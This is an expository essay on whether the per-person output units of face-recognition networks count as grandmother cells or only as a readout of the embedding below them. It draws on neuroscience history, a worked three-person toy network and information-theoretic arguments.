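# Is the Top Layer of a Face-Recognition Network a Set of Grandmother Units or a Readout?

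## The parts of a face-recognition network and the idea of a grandmother cell

A face-recognition network is a computer program that turns a photograph of a face into numbers that can be used to identify the person. It is an artificial neural network, which consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes on a single number, its activation. The weights come from training, in which an automatic procedure adjusts them using a large collection of photographs, each labelled with the name of the person in it.

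During training, many face-recognition networks end in a layer with one unit for each person in the collection. If training goes well, a photograph of a person activates that person's unit most strongly. These units look much like the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that responds to one's grandmother and to nothing else, which neuroscientists have argued about since the late 1960s. Whether the likeness goes any deeper is open to dispute. On the rival view, the layers below have already identified the person, and the final unit only converts their result into a convenient form.

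### From a photograph to a name

In *DeepFace*, Taigman, Yang and colleagues (2014) describe a face-recognition network they built at Facebook. The network is old, but its stages are easy to follow and later networks keep roughly the same order. Before a picture enters the network, software finds landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and warps the picture so that the face points straight ahead. The result is an image of 152 by 152 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, or 69,312 numbers in all.

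The first layer is convolutional and has 32 filters, each a small grid of weights covering 11 by 11 pixels in the three colours. Each filter slides across the whole picture, and at every position the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. This produces a map of where in the picture the filter's pattern occurs. The rectifier, or ReLU, then replaces every negative value with zero. Pooling keeps only the largest value in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood of a map, so a small shift of the face makes little difference. Pooling also discards the exact position of fine detail, so Taigman and colleagues used it only once. After a second convolutional layer, the network has extracted little more than edges and texture.

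The next three layers still work on patches, but they use different filters at each location because the region between eye and eyebrow differs from the region between nose and mouth. A unit in the last of these layers depends on a patch of 74 by 74 pixels, nearly half the width of the picture. Each unit in the following layer takes input from all the units in the layer before it, so it can combine, for example, the shape of the eyes with the position of the mouth. The activations of this layer form a list of numbers that describes the whole face, usually called the embedding and written h. The next layer, the identity layer, takes h as input and has one unit per person, called an identity unit.

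Layer sizes vary between networks. *Deep Learning Face Representation from Predicting 10,000 Classes* (Sun, Wang and Tang, 2014) used an embedding of only 160 numbers to feed about 10,000 identity units. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) used 512 numbers, and its largest training set had about 94,000 people. In both cases the embedding is far smaller than the identity layer. Sun and colleagues intended this, because 160 numbers are too few for each of thousands of people to have their own, so the embedding has to consist of features that many faces share.

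Some face networks never have an identity layer. Deng and colleagues distinguish training a network to name people from training the embedding directly. Direct training compares photographs in threes, so that two pictures of one person end up closer together than either is to a picture of someone else. The question of grandmother units arises only for networks trained to name people.

### Logits, probabilities and what training changes

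Each identity unit k has a weight vector w_k, with one weight for each number in the embedding, and a constant b_k. Its raw score, or logit, is

z_k = w_k · h + b_k

The dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Nothing else happens in the unit. Taigman and colleagues applied the rectifier after every convolutional, locally connected and fully connected layer except this one, so a logit can be negative. To turn the logits into probabilities, the network applies a formula called the softmax:

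p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum over all people j makes the scores add up to 1. Each person's probability therefore depends on everyone's logit. If all logits rise by the same amount, the probabilities do not change.

Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is. For a photograph of person t this is the cross-entropy loss,

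L = −log p_t

which is zero when the network gives the right person a probability of 1, about 0.69 when it gives 0.5, and about 4.6 when it gives 0.01. A procedure called backpropagation calculates how the loss would change with a small change in each weight, and a second procedure, gradient descent, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For the logits the calculation comes out very simply. The slope of the loss with respect to z_k is p_k − 1 for the person in the photograph and p_k for everyone else.

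The weight vector of the person in the photograph then moves towards h, and the weight vectors of all the others move away from it, each in proportion to the probability that the network wrongly gave that person. The error also travels back through the identity weights into the embedding and every layer below it. The embedding and the identity layer therefore develop together, and the errors of the identity units shape the embedding.

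Deng and colleagues tightened this scheme by setting all the constants to zero and fixing the length of every weight vector and embedding, so that each logit is 64 times the cosine of the angle between the two. During training they also added a margin of 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, to the angle for the correct person. Without the margin, a photograph whose embedding is 30 degrees from its person's weight vector would score about 55. With the margin it scores about 33, so training has to bring the two closer together to reduce the loss. In a network trained this way, each weight vector ends up near the middle of its person's embeddings, about 14 degrees away on average, so Deng and colleagues describe it as a kind of centre for the person.

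### A toy network with three people

A network small enough to check by hand will be useful throughout. Let it have an embedding of three numbers and an identity layer for three people, Ann, Bea and Cal, with all constants zero and these weight vectors:

- Ann: w = (1, 1, 0)
- Bea: w = (1, 0, 1)
- Cal: w = (0, 1, 1)

Suppose the lower layers turn a photograph of Ann into h = (1, 1, 0). Ann's logit is then 1×1 + 1×1 + 0×0 = 2, while Bea's and Cal's are each 1. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 2.72, and Ann's share of their sum is about 0.58. If photographs of Bea and Cal likewise produce embeddings equal to their own weight vectors, the network's outputs for the three photographs fit into a small table.

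| Photograph of | Embedding h | Ann's logit | Bea's logit | Cal's logit | Probability of the right person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Bea | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Cal | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.58 |

The network always ranks the right person first. The probability of 0.58 is fairly low because it reflects the scale of the weights. Doubling every weight gives logits of 4, 2 and 2 for Ann's photograph and raises her probability to 0.79, but the ranking stays the same.

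One step of training on Ann's photograph shows both effects of the loss. The slope is 0.58 − 1 = −0.42 for Ann's logit and 0.21 for each of the other two. With a step size of 0.1, Ann's weights grow from (1, 1, 0) to about (1.04, 1.04, 0), Bea's change from (1, 0, 1) to about (0.98, −0.02, 1), and Cal's change correspondingly. If the photograph still gives the same h, Ann's probability is now 0.61. The error passed down to the embedding also pushes the lower layers towards an h whose first two numbers are larger and whose third is smaller. This makes Ann easier to tell apart in the embedding, before the identity units process it.

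The toy leaves out nearly everything that makes face recognition hard. Real photographs of Ann differ in pose, lighting and age, so their embeddings differ too. But the toy's last step uses the same arithmetic as the last step of a full-sized network.

### Two different layers that researchers call the top

Developers commonly discard the identity layer after training. *L2-constrained Softmax Loss for Discriminative Face Verification* (Ranjan, Castillo and Chellappa, 2017) describes the typical procedure, which is to train the network to name people, then use the output of the second-to-last layer as the description of a face and compare two photographs by comparing their descriptions. Deng and colleagues follow the same procedure. The identity layer they discard has about 43.5 million weights for a training set of 85,000 people and an embedding of 512 numbers.

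In papers on face recognition, "top layer" can mean either the identity layer or the embedding layer below it. Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, studied a 101-layer network trained on 58,020 people. They removed the final layer after training, and they use "top layer" for the 512-unit layer that was below it. Taigman and colleagues use the phrase for the identity layer, so their network "without the top layer" ends at the embedding. Elsewhere in the same paper, they call both layers "the top two layers". Sun and colleagues place their 160 features in the "top layers", although 10,000 identity units sit above them.

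Confusing the two layers matters because they behave very differently. Parde and colleagues conclude that no single top-layer unit can be interpreted as standing for a particular person. Their finding concerns the embedding. The 58,020 identity units, which are the candidates for grandmother units, were no longer there to measure, so the finding doesn't rule out grandmother units among them. From here on, "embedding" means the list h and "identity layer" means the layer with one unit per person, whatever words a given paper uses.

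### Konorski's gnostic units and Lettvin's story

The idea that a single cell might stand for a single person comes partly from *Integrative Activity of the Brain* (1967), in which the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed that the brain contains "gnostic" units, single neurons that respond to complex things such as a face, a hand or an emotional expression. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) traces the proposal to three bodies of work. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found that cells in the cat's visual cortex become more selective from one stage to the next, and also more tolerant of where a stimulus falls on the retina. Karl Pribram, Mortimer Mishkin and others had shown that damage to the inferior temporal cortex, an area on the lower side of the brain, impairs visual discrimination in monkeys. Konorski also knew from neurology, partly from his own patients,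 that brain damage can take away the recognition of one category of things, such as faces, and spare others. He extended Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy to include cells for particular objects, and used those cells to explain why patients could lose one category and keep the rest.

The resemblance between a face network and Konorski's model of the brain is partly deliberate. Parde and colleagues point out that deep networks were designed to parallel the primate visual system. Engineers borrowed the idea of a hierarchy of increasingly selective units and then, for their own reasons, put one unit per person at the end.

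The name came from Jerome Lettvin, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who did not know of Konorski's proposal. In a lecture course, he told his students about a fictional neurosurgeon in the Urals, Akakhi Akakhievitch, who finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, "whether animate or stuffed", seen from any side and even in caricature. Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel *Portnoy's Complaint*, comes to his office, and the surgeon removes all of his mother cells. When Portnoy wakes up, he remembers the red dress that moved around the house and the blintzes he ate on Thursdays, but not who wore the dress or cooked the blintzes. He still understands what a mother is but can't remember his own. The surgeon then goes on to study grandmother cells.

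Sources disagree slightly about the date. The summary of Gross's essay gives 1967, but its text gives "around 1969", and Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept* gives 1969. The later date must be right for the story in this form, since Roth's novel came out in 1969. Thomas and French, in *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* (2016), also put Lettvin two years after Konorski.

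Lettvin's story is a joke, but it sets fairly exact conditions, and an identity unit meets some of them better than others. His surgeon found thousands of mother cells, and Gross's definition allows many cells for one grandmother, provided that they all respond alike, in which case losing a few need not matter. But a face network has exactly one identity unit per person. Lettvin's cells responded to a mother in the abstract, and Gross notes that the original grandmother cell was not restricted to vision, whereas an identity unit's only input comes from pixels. For vision alone, Gross requires the cell to respond to only one face, across changes of size, orientation and colour. The surgeon also removed the mother cells and looked at what Portnoy could no longer do. Experimenters call this ablation, and in an artificial network it amounts to setting a unit's activation to zero.

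Nobody has done Akakhievitch's operation on a person, but strokes and injuries sometimes come close. Thomas and French looked for patients who had lost the ability to recognize a single, highly familiar object and found no reported cases. They take this as a sign that grandmother cells, if they exist, have no causal role. The inference seems weak if the cells are as numerous as in Lettvin's story and scattered among others, because a stroke would then rarely destroy all of them and nothing else. The experiment is much cleaner on a network, where each person has one known unit.

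### Localist codes, distributed codes and readouts

Textbooks mostly use the grandmother cell as an extreme against which to explain the alternative. The general name for this extreme is a localist code, in which a single unit stands for one thing and one can interpret its activity without looking at any other unit. In a distributed code, a thing corresponds to a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things. Horace Barlow, who criticised the grandmother cell in 1972, took an intermediate position and thought that a percept needed a small number of cells together. William James had attached consciousness to a single "pontifical" cell in 1890, and Barlow called his cells "cardinal" because cardinals rank below popes and are more numerous.

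The toy network has both kinds of code. Its embedding is distributed. The first number is 1 for both Ann and Bea, and the second is 1 for both Ann and Cal, so it takes both numbers to identify Ann. Sun and colleagues likewise describe their 160 features as "compact and distributed representations" in which units have to work together. The identity layer appears to be localist, because finding out about Ann requires looking at only one unit.

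Whether a code is localist, sparse or distributed depends on which attribute one is asking about. Suppose the first number of the toy embedding measured how round a face is, and that Ann and Bea have round faces. That unit would belong to a distributed code for persons and a localist code for roundness. Parde and colleagues make this point about real embeddings, where the same 512 units carry information about identity, gender and viewpoint.

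A readout is a unit or formula that extracts an answer from information already present in the units that feed it. The clearest examples are layers that researchers add to a trained network, because the information these layers use is already in the network's features. *Challenging the Classical View* (2023), a study of identity and facial expression, took the features of a network trained to recognize one or the other and trained a new "readout layer" on them to label identity or expression.

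Unlike a layer added after training, an identity layer is present from the start of training, and its errors shape the embedding. But the trained layer still computes a weighted sum, as an added layer would. In the toy network, Ann's logit is the sum of the first two numbers of h.

Both sides agree that Ann's unit indicates Ann. Its activation is 2 when she is in the photograph and 1 when Bea or Cal is, so it is a reliable sign of her presence. A thermometer indicates the weather outdoors in the same sense, but few people would say that it represents the weather. The dispute is over whether Ann's unit also represents her. If it is a grandmother unit, the unit itself represents Ann in the network. If it is a readout, whatever represents Ann is in h, the layer below, in the pattern (1, 1, 0), and the unit only adds two numbers.

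## The case that an identity unit is a grandmother unit

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, is one of the few researchers who defend grandmother cells. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, he names Mike Page, Simon Thorpe and himself as examples of the "few oddballs" who take the idea seriously. They hold a localist view of the brain and have set out fairly precisely the conditions under which one cell would stand for one person. These conditions also apply to artificial units, and an identity unit meets most of them.

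### What localists require of a unit

Localists and their critics both cite Horace Barlow's 1972 paper, which criticised the grandmother cell, in support of their views. By 2009 Barlow had come to believe that grandmother cells exist and "can now be recorded from and studied reliably", as quoted in Roy (2013), *An extension of the localist representation theory*. Page argued for localist models in psychology in a 2000 manifesto, and Bowers extended the argument to the brain in 2009. On Bowers's criterion, which Roy also quotes, a localist unit "codes for one familiar thing", does not directly contribute to representing anything else, and has an output that one can interpret by itself.

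Bowers limits his claim to what is familiar. He never claimed that the brain has cells for strangers' faces or for words that nobody has read before, and he complains that critics keep testing that version. Bowers, Martin and Gale repeat the complaint in the title of a later paper, *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*. For a face network, the familiar people are those in its training set.

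Asim Roy, an information-systems researcher at Arizona State University, uses a weaker criterion than Bowers. In *A theory of the brain* (2012), he requires only that a unit have "meaning and interpretation" without reference to other units. His example is the interactive activation model of reading, which James McClelland and David Rumelhart published in 1981. It has units for strokes at the bottom, letters in the middle and whole words at the top. A letter unit responds to many words, but Roy still counts it as localist because it means one letter.

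Ann's unit passes Roy's test, but so does a thermometer, because one can interpret its reading without consulting any other instrument. His test can't distinguish a grandmother unit from a readout. Bowers's criterion might, since it requires the unit to code for Ann. It also excludes units that help represent other things, but an identity unit meets this condition because no layer lies above it. However, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, a reply to Bowers, Plaut and McClelland (2010) object that he never defined "codes for".

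Without an agreed definition, we can still check Ann's unit against the properties that people have expected of grandmother cells. It should respond selectively to Ann, whatever the view or lighting. Removing it should stop the network from recognizing Ann without affecting its recognition of anyone else. Under the strictest definitions, it should also respond to her name or voice.

### Selectivity and lookalikes

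Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, measure a unit's selectivity as its weakest response to the thing it supposedly codes for minus its strongest response to anything else. Their units' activations range from 0 to 1, so selectivity ranges from −1 to 1, and they mostly count a unit as localist if its selectivity is above 0.5. If selectivity is positive, some activation threshold separates the thing from everything else tested.

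For Ann's unit in the toy network, the result is 2 − 1 = 1. But a logit can take any value, so the threshold of 0.5 has no fixed meaning for it. Softmax probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and Ann's is 0.58 for her own photograph and 0.21 for each of the others. The difference is just over a third, which is below the threshold. Doubling all the weights raises it to about 0.68, above the threshold, without changing whom the network names, so the sign of the result matters more than its size.

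Ann's unit also responds to Bea and Cal, at half strength, because each of them shares a feature with her. It can still be a grandmother unit, since localists have never required such a unit to respond to only one person. On Bowers's account, the cell responds most strongly to one familiar thing and more weakly to similar things, and recognition occurs when its activity passes a threshold. In the toy example, any threshold between 1 and 2 separates Ann from Bea and Cal. Similarly, in the interactive activation model, the letters of "blur" partly activate the unit for "blue".

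Plaut and McClelland accept that localist units behave this way, but they argue that if such units respond to several things and the brain keeps duplicates of each unit, recordings of activity will look much the same under a localist code as under a distributed one. They discuss an experiment on monkeys in which one neuron out of 850 responded strongly to one of 27 faces and weakly to another, but nobody knows how it would have responded to a 28th. This is a serious problem for the neuroscience but much less of one for a face network, where anyone with the training set can present every photograph in it to every unit, though they still can't test every possible stranger.

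Bowers's threshold is hard to apply to Ann's logit, because ordinary training doesn't guarantee that any fixed value of it means "Ann". Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The network therefore has to compare her logit with everyone else's to name her, which is not quite interpreting one unit by itself. Deng and colleagues' design comes closer to what localists want, because each logit depends only on the angle between the embedding and a person's weight vector. An embedding 14 degrees from Ann's weight vector always scores about 62, and one at right angles to it always scores 0.

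### Whether the labels alone make the unit selective

A sceptic can say that none of this selectivity is a discovery, because the developers assigned one unit to Ann and trained the network until that unit responded to her. This objection can also be made against Bowers. In *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks* (2017), he cites many reports of units with interpretable preferred images as evidence of localist coding, and he notes that most of these reports concern output units.

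Bowers's best reply comes from simulations in which selective units appeared without anyone assigning them. In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations*, Bowers, Vankov, Damian and Davis (2014) trained a recurrent network to hold several words at once. Such a network can retain earlier input because its units feed back on themselves. Some of the units came to respond to a single letter or a single word. The network developed more of these units when it had to hold more words together, and it developed a distributed code instead when it had to remember only one word at a time.

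Their explanation is the "superposition catastrophe", which the toy embedding can illustrate. Suppose each of its three numbers could only be on or off, and the network had to represent two people at once. Ann is (1, 1, 0) and Bea is (1, 0, 1), so together they switch on all three numbers. Ann and Cal also produce (1, 1, 1), as do Bea and Cal, so the pair can't be identified from the pattern. With one unit per person, Ann's and Bea's units would be on and Cal's would be off, so it would be clear which pair was present.

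The 2015 study by Bowers and colleagues narrows down when this happens. Their network had 200 hidden units (units between input and output). Each word was a consonant, a vowel and another consonant, which gave 1,000 possible words. They trained the network on 30 or 300 of these words, either singly or in lists of up to nine. Only lists drawn from the larger vocabulary produced selective units, which covered 14 of the 30 letters at the 0.5 threshold. Cutting the hidden layer to as few as 10 units made the single-word task harder but produced no selective units. The pressure to form them therefore seems to come from holding many things at once, not from difficulty in general.

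The 2015 study refutes the claim that selective units arise only where somebody puts them, but it gives limited support to the view that Ann's unit is a grandmother unit. Its network had one input unit and one output unit for each letter, so a hidden unit for K copied a division that the experimenters had already built into the inputs and outputs. A network that names one face per photograph also doesn't have to keep several people apart at once. In *Do arbitrary input-output mappings in parallel distributed processing networks require localist coding?*, Vankov and Bowers (2017) report the closest result for faces. They found a few person-specific hidden units in a network whose outputs were random patterns with no unit per person.

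The localist can reply more simply that a unit's origin doesn't determine what it codes for. The word units in the interactive activation model are the textbook example of localist units, and McClelland and Rumelhart assigned them by hand. People, too, often learn whose face they are looking at because someone tells them. This reply seems right to the extent that Bowers's criterion concerns only what the finished unit does. It also means that an identity unit's selectivity is weak evidence about what networks or brains would do without supervision.

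### Changes of view and lighting

In Barlow's later account, a grandmother cell is selective for some differences and indifferent to others. Training pushes an identity layer toward this combination, because the loss falls when every photograph of Ann, from any angle, gives her unit the highest logit. Suppose Ann turns her head and the lower layers produce h = (0.8, 0.9, 0.3) instead of (1, 1, 0). Her logit is then 1.7, which is higher than Bea's 1.1 and Cal's 1.2 and still above a threshold of 1.5.

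The unit's tolerance to changes in view comes mostly from the lower layers. If they gave very different embeddings for Ann's left and right profiles, one weighted sum could hardly respond to both and to nobody else. Localists don't regard this dependence as a defect, since in Barlow's account a hierarchy of processing stages creates the cell, and Bowers also puts his hypothetical units at the top of a hierarchy. They would need to worry only if the unit failed to respond to Ann in ordinary photographs. Its tolerance also depends on the training set, and a network trained only on frontal photographs of Ann might well fail to recognize her in profile.

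### Removing Ann's unit

The operation in Lettvin's story is easy to carry out on the toy network, by setting Ann's logit to zero. For comparison, the last column of the table shows the effect of instead setting the first number of the embedding to zero. The three figures in each cell are the logits of Ann, Bea and Cal.

| Photograph of | Intact network | Without Ann's identity unit | Without the first embedding unit |
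|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2, 1, 1: Ann | 0, 1, 1: Bea and Cal tie | 1, 0, 1: Ann and Cal tie |
| Bea | 1, 2, 1: Bea | 0, 2, 1: Bea | 0, 1, 1: Bea and Cal tie |
| Cal | 1, 1, 2: Cal | 0, 1, 2: Cal | 1, 1, 2: Cal |

With Ann's unit set to zero, her photograph gives Bea and Cal equal logits of 1, so the network can only guess between two wrong answers. It still names Bea and Cal correctly from their own photographs, and the probability of the right answer rises from 0.58 to about 0.67. But removing the embedding unit impairs recognition of both Ann and Bea, who share that feature. In a full-sized network, logits can be negative, and a logit of zero would be the highest if all the others were below zero. The experimenter should then delete the unit from the comparison instead of setting it to zero.

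Plaut and McClelland describe the same effect in the interactive activation model. If one removes the unit for "time", the model no longer treats "time" as a word. The effects were less clear-cut in a 2015 study by Bowers and colleagues. When they removed a unit selective for one letter, the network failed on average on 25% of the words containing that letter and on almost none of the others. Two units responded selectively to the letter i. Removing one made the network fail on every word containing i, while removing the other, which had a selectivity of 0.99, did no harm.

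Such mixed results do not trouble localists, because they expect the brain to keep many copies of each grandmother cell, so losing one would hardly matter. Ann's unit passes a stricter test than they set, but this is because the network's only route to Ann's name ends at her unit. Cutting that route would have the same effect whether the unit represented Ann or merely read out an embedding that stays at (1, 1, 0) throughout.

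### Names, voices and drawings

Roy's stricter definition requires a grandmother cell to represent a concept, whichever sense the concept comes through. He has in mind neurons like the one in a patient's brain that responded to pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name. An identity unit doesn't meet this definition. The network takes only pictures, so it can't receive a recording of Ann's voice. It can't use her written name either, because the software that prepares the pictures looks for a face. It could receive a drawing of Ann, but training on photographs doesn't ensure that her unit would respond to it.

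How much this failure matters depends on the claim. Roy himself accepts cells that respond to only one sense as evidence for grandmother cells, provided that they generalize over a category, and Bowers's hypothesis concerns the visual recognition of familiar faces, words and objects. On those terms an identity unit can still qualify, but it would stand for Ann's face, not for Ann as a person one might also hear, remember or read about.

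### What the weights store

The argument I find hardest to dismiss on the localist side concerns memory, and Plaut and McClelland supply most of it.

They distinguish the activity a picture evokes from the knowledge that makes the network respond as it does. The activity lasts only while the picture is shown, but the knowledge is stored in the connection weights. They suggest that Bowers's claims make most sense as claims about knowledge. On this reading, a unit codes for a thing if what the system has learned about that thing is stored in the unit's own connections.

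Ann's unit does well by that standard. Every training photograph helps shape the weights of the lower layers, and the network uses those weights for everybody. The vector w_Ann is the only set of numbers in the network that is specific to Ann. In the network of Deng and colleagues, this vector lies near the middle of her embeddings, so it summarizes how she looks. Like a memory, it persists when no photograph is present.

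The separation is not complete. The training step worked through earlier changed Ann's weights, Bea's weights and the layers below. A little of what the network learned from Ann's picture is therefore stored in Bea's unit, which now tends to respond less to Ann's features. Also, w_Ann describes Ann only in terms of the embedding's features, so the same numbers attached to a different network would describe nobody in particular. Still, the knowledge that distinguishes Ann from other people is far more concentrated in her unit than anywhere else.

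### Toast, tulips and what counts as one thing

Plaut and McClelland's main objection concerns the other half of Bowers's phrase, the "one familiar thing". They grant that somebody's grandmother is a fairly clear case, but they ask about the piece of toast that Bowers ate on the morning of February 28, 2009, and about one of the tulips on McClelland's dining-room table. Bowers encountered that piece of toast only once, so he must have recognized it from what he had learned about other toast.

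A localist could assign one unit to toast in general, but toast varies in its bread, browning and butter. However finely the localist divides toast into types, some distinction that matters in some context will be lost. Alternatively, every piece of toast could have its own unit, but recognizing a new piece would then draw on the units for many old pieces, so no single unit would hold the knowledge. Plaut and McClelland conclude that overlapping patterns handle such cases better, because the overlap represents what two pieces of toast have in common and the rest how they differ.

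Bowers answered in 2010 that his theory requires a unit only for each class of familiar things that a person treats as equivalent. On this theory, McClelland needs a unit for a particular tulip only if he can tell it from other tulips. Otherwise a general tulip unit is enough, and how each flower looks to him may depend on all the neurons active across every level of the visual system.

Much of this dispute doesn't apply to a face network, because its developers decide in advance what counts as one thing. All the photographs labelled "Ann" belong together, and the list of people is finite. But the unit still loses the distinctions between Ann smiling and Ann frowning, or Ann at 20 and Ann at 60. These differences can at most make her unit respond somewhat more or less strongly, and the difference that caused a change can't be identified from the strength of the response. If Bowers's answer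 about the tulip carries over, the unit represents who is in the photograph, and the pattern of activity across the layers below represents everything else about how she looks there.

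## The case that an identity unit is only a readout

An identity unit's score is a weighted sum of the embedding's values, so it can't contain any information about the person in the photograph that the embedding lacks. On the readout view, the lower layers have therefore already recognized Ann by the time her unit receives any input.

### The argument from information

Information theory gives this argument an exact form. The entropy H(Y) measures how uncertain we are about some unknown Y, here the identity of the person. The mutual information between Y and a signal X is the amount by which knowing X reduces that uncertainty:

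I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Suppose Ann, Bea and Cal are equally likely to appear in front of the toy network. The uncertainty about who appears is then log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Each person produces a different embedding h, so h removes all of that uncertainty. Ann's logit is 2 for Ann and 1 for the other two, so it identifies the person a third of the time and otherwise leaves Bea and Cal equally likely. It therefore carries about 0.92 bits.

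The data processing inequality says that no computation on a signal can increase the information the signal carries about something else. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, write it as I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y), where t is any function. The identity layer is a function that turns h into the list of logits z, so

I(z; Y) ≤ I(h; Y)

The same holds for a single logit, which in the toy network carries 0.92 bits against the embedding's 1.58.

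The data processing inequality is true, but it doesn't apply only to identity units. Xu and colleagues point out that it also applies to pixels and features, since no function of an image's pixels can carry more information about the label than the pixels do. If a layer that adds no information is only a readout, then the embedding is only a readout of the photograph, and no part of the network recognizes anybody.

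### Information that a limited reader can use

What the lower layers change is how easily one can get at the information. Xu and colleagues measure this by asking how well a reader with limited means can guess Y. The reader may use only the prediction formulas in some family V. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average cross-entropy loss that a formula in V can reach when it has X to work with, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can reach without X. The usable information is the difference:

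I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible formula, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, computation can increase it. Decrypting a message, for example, adds no information in the ordinary sense, but it helps a reader who can't break the cipher. *Data Checklist* (2024) likewise describes features as making existing information more usable without creating any. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses the idea to explain why learning representations helps.

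The case for a readout is much stronger in these terms. Let V contain weighted sums followed by a softmax, which is the kind of formula that the identity layer itself uses. A reader of this kind does badly with raw pixels, because a change of lighting can alter Ann's picture more than swapping her for Bea would. It does well with h, as the accuracy of a trained network shows. The lower layers have therefore created a great deal of usable information. Now give the same reader the logits instead of h. It multiplies them by some weights A and adds some constants c, and the result is

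A z + c = A(W h + b) + c = (A W) h + (A b + c)

where each row of the matrix W is one identity unit's weight vector. The right-hand side is again a weighted sum of h plus constants. Whatever a linear reader can do with the logits, it could already do with the embedding, so for this reader the identity layer adds nothing.

A weaker reader, one that can only compare one number with a threshold, would gain from the identity layer. It can use Ann's unit to find Ann, but Parde and colleagues found no embedding unit that one could interpret as standing for a person. (The toy network is too small to show this difference, because the third number of its embedding happens to be zero only for Ann.) The identity layer therefore does part of the computation, but only the last and easiest part. That part is easy because training has arranged the embedding to suit it.

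Neuroscientists often use a linear reader to decide whether a brain area contains information explicitly. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) quotes a definition by Misaki and colleagues that counts information as explicit if a single unit receiving the pattern could read it out in one step. Ann's unit reads out her identity from h in one step, so by this definition it can work only if her identity is already explicit in h.

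### What a representation needs besides correlation

Ritchie and colleagues quote the definition to criticize an inference people draw from it, which they call the "decoder's dictum". According to the dictum, if a classifier can decode something from brain activity, that is strong evidence that the activity represents it. They argue that this is false, because a classifier may succeed by using information that the brain doesn't use. For instance, the visual area V5 is specialized for motion and V1 is not, yet Seymour and colleagues, whose work they cite, reached 86% accuracy decoding from V1 and only 65% from V5.

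They count an internal state as a representation only if it carries information and has a role in the system because of that information. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to explain what networks do by their internal workings, have come to a similar position. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set out five principles for such research. The second is that researchers should distinguish between the information they can decode from a layer and the information that later computations use. They note that in human vision, researchers can decode an object's category from many brain areas, but activity in only some of those areas predicts how people categorize the object. Artificial networks can likewise encode properties of language that their task doesn't require.

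Authors use "represented" differently, which can make them appear to disagree. Hu and colleagues call information represented if one can decode it, and treat its use as a separate question. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, require more than decodability. For example, if a layer's activity predicts that a language model will refuse a request, they accept that refusal is decodable from the layer, but not that the model represents refusal there. Their usage fits the dispute over Ann's unit better, because both sides already agree that one can decode Ann's presence from it.

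*A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience* (Baker, Lansdell and Kording, 2021) draws four criteria for representation from the philosophical literature. Activity that represents a thing must correspond to it, help cause behaviour related to it, have that causal role exclusively, and have a purpose that distinguishes correct cases from mistakes. According to Penn Today's *defining neural representation*, the later published version has three aspects: correlation, causal role and purpose.

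Ann's unit clearly meets the criterion of correspondence. It also helps cause the network to name her, since the network stops naming her when the unit is deleted. The exclusive role is harder to establish. Baker and colleagues warn that activity can correspond to a thing and be necessary for behaviour towards it, yet be only a "causal relay" that represents nothing in particular. Ann's unit could be such a relay, so deleting it did not settle whether it represents her.

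In their third principle, Hu and colleagues make the same distinction between showing that a component matters and showing what it does. Their example is a brain region involved in zebra finch song. If researchers silence the region briefly, singing breaks down at once, but after permanent damage the birds recover their song. The sudden silencing disturbed other regions downstream, so its effect did not show what the region itself contributed.

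### The possibility of error

The last of the four criteria is that a representation can be wrong, as a map of a town can be and a puddle left by rain can't. Baker and colleagues hold that to say what a system represents, one must also be able to say when it misrepresents. A component's purpose sets the standard for error, and on one family of theories that purpose is whatever the component did in the past that explains why it is there now. That history can come from evolution or, according to Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), from learning with feedback.

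Training is learning with feedback, and it gives Ann's unit a fairly definite purpose. The unit has its present weights because they gave high scores to photographs of Ann and low scores to photographs of other people. Suppose an odd photograph of Bea produces h = (1, 0.7, 0.5). The logits are then 1.7 for Ann, 1.5 for Bea and 1.2 for Cal, so the network labels the photograph "Ann". This is a mistake by the standard set in training, even though every sum is correct.

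A defender of the readout view can say that the mistake was already in h and that Ann's unit only passed it on. This seems only partly right, because the list (1, 0.7, 0.5) isn't wrong about anybody until weights connect it with a person, and slightly different weights might have assigned it to Bea. But training shaped the lower layers too, so they also have a purpose they can fail to fulfil. The possibility of error therefore favours neither the embedding nor the identity unit.

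### Who uses the identity unit's score

The network itself uses the embedding h, because every identity unit takes h as its input. *Distinguishing Representations as Origin and Representations as Input* even argues that we must ultimately understand all representations in the brain as inputs to individual neurons. On that account, the pattern across h is a representation that Ann's unit receives.

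In a plain classifier, nothing comes after the identity layer except the softmax and the choice of an answer. During training, the loss uses Ann's score to work out how to change the weights. Once training ends, that user is gone, and the remaining one is the person who reads the answer, or a program that prints it. (Connecting the score to a lock or a spoken greeting would add another, which is a separate matter.)

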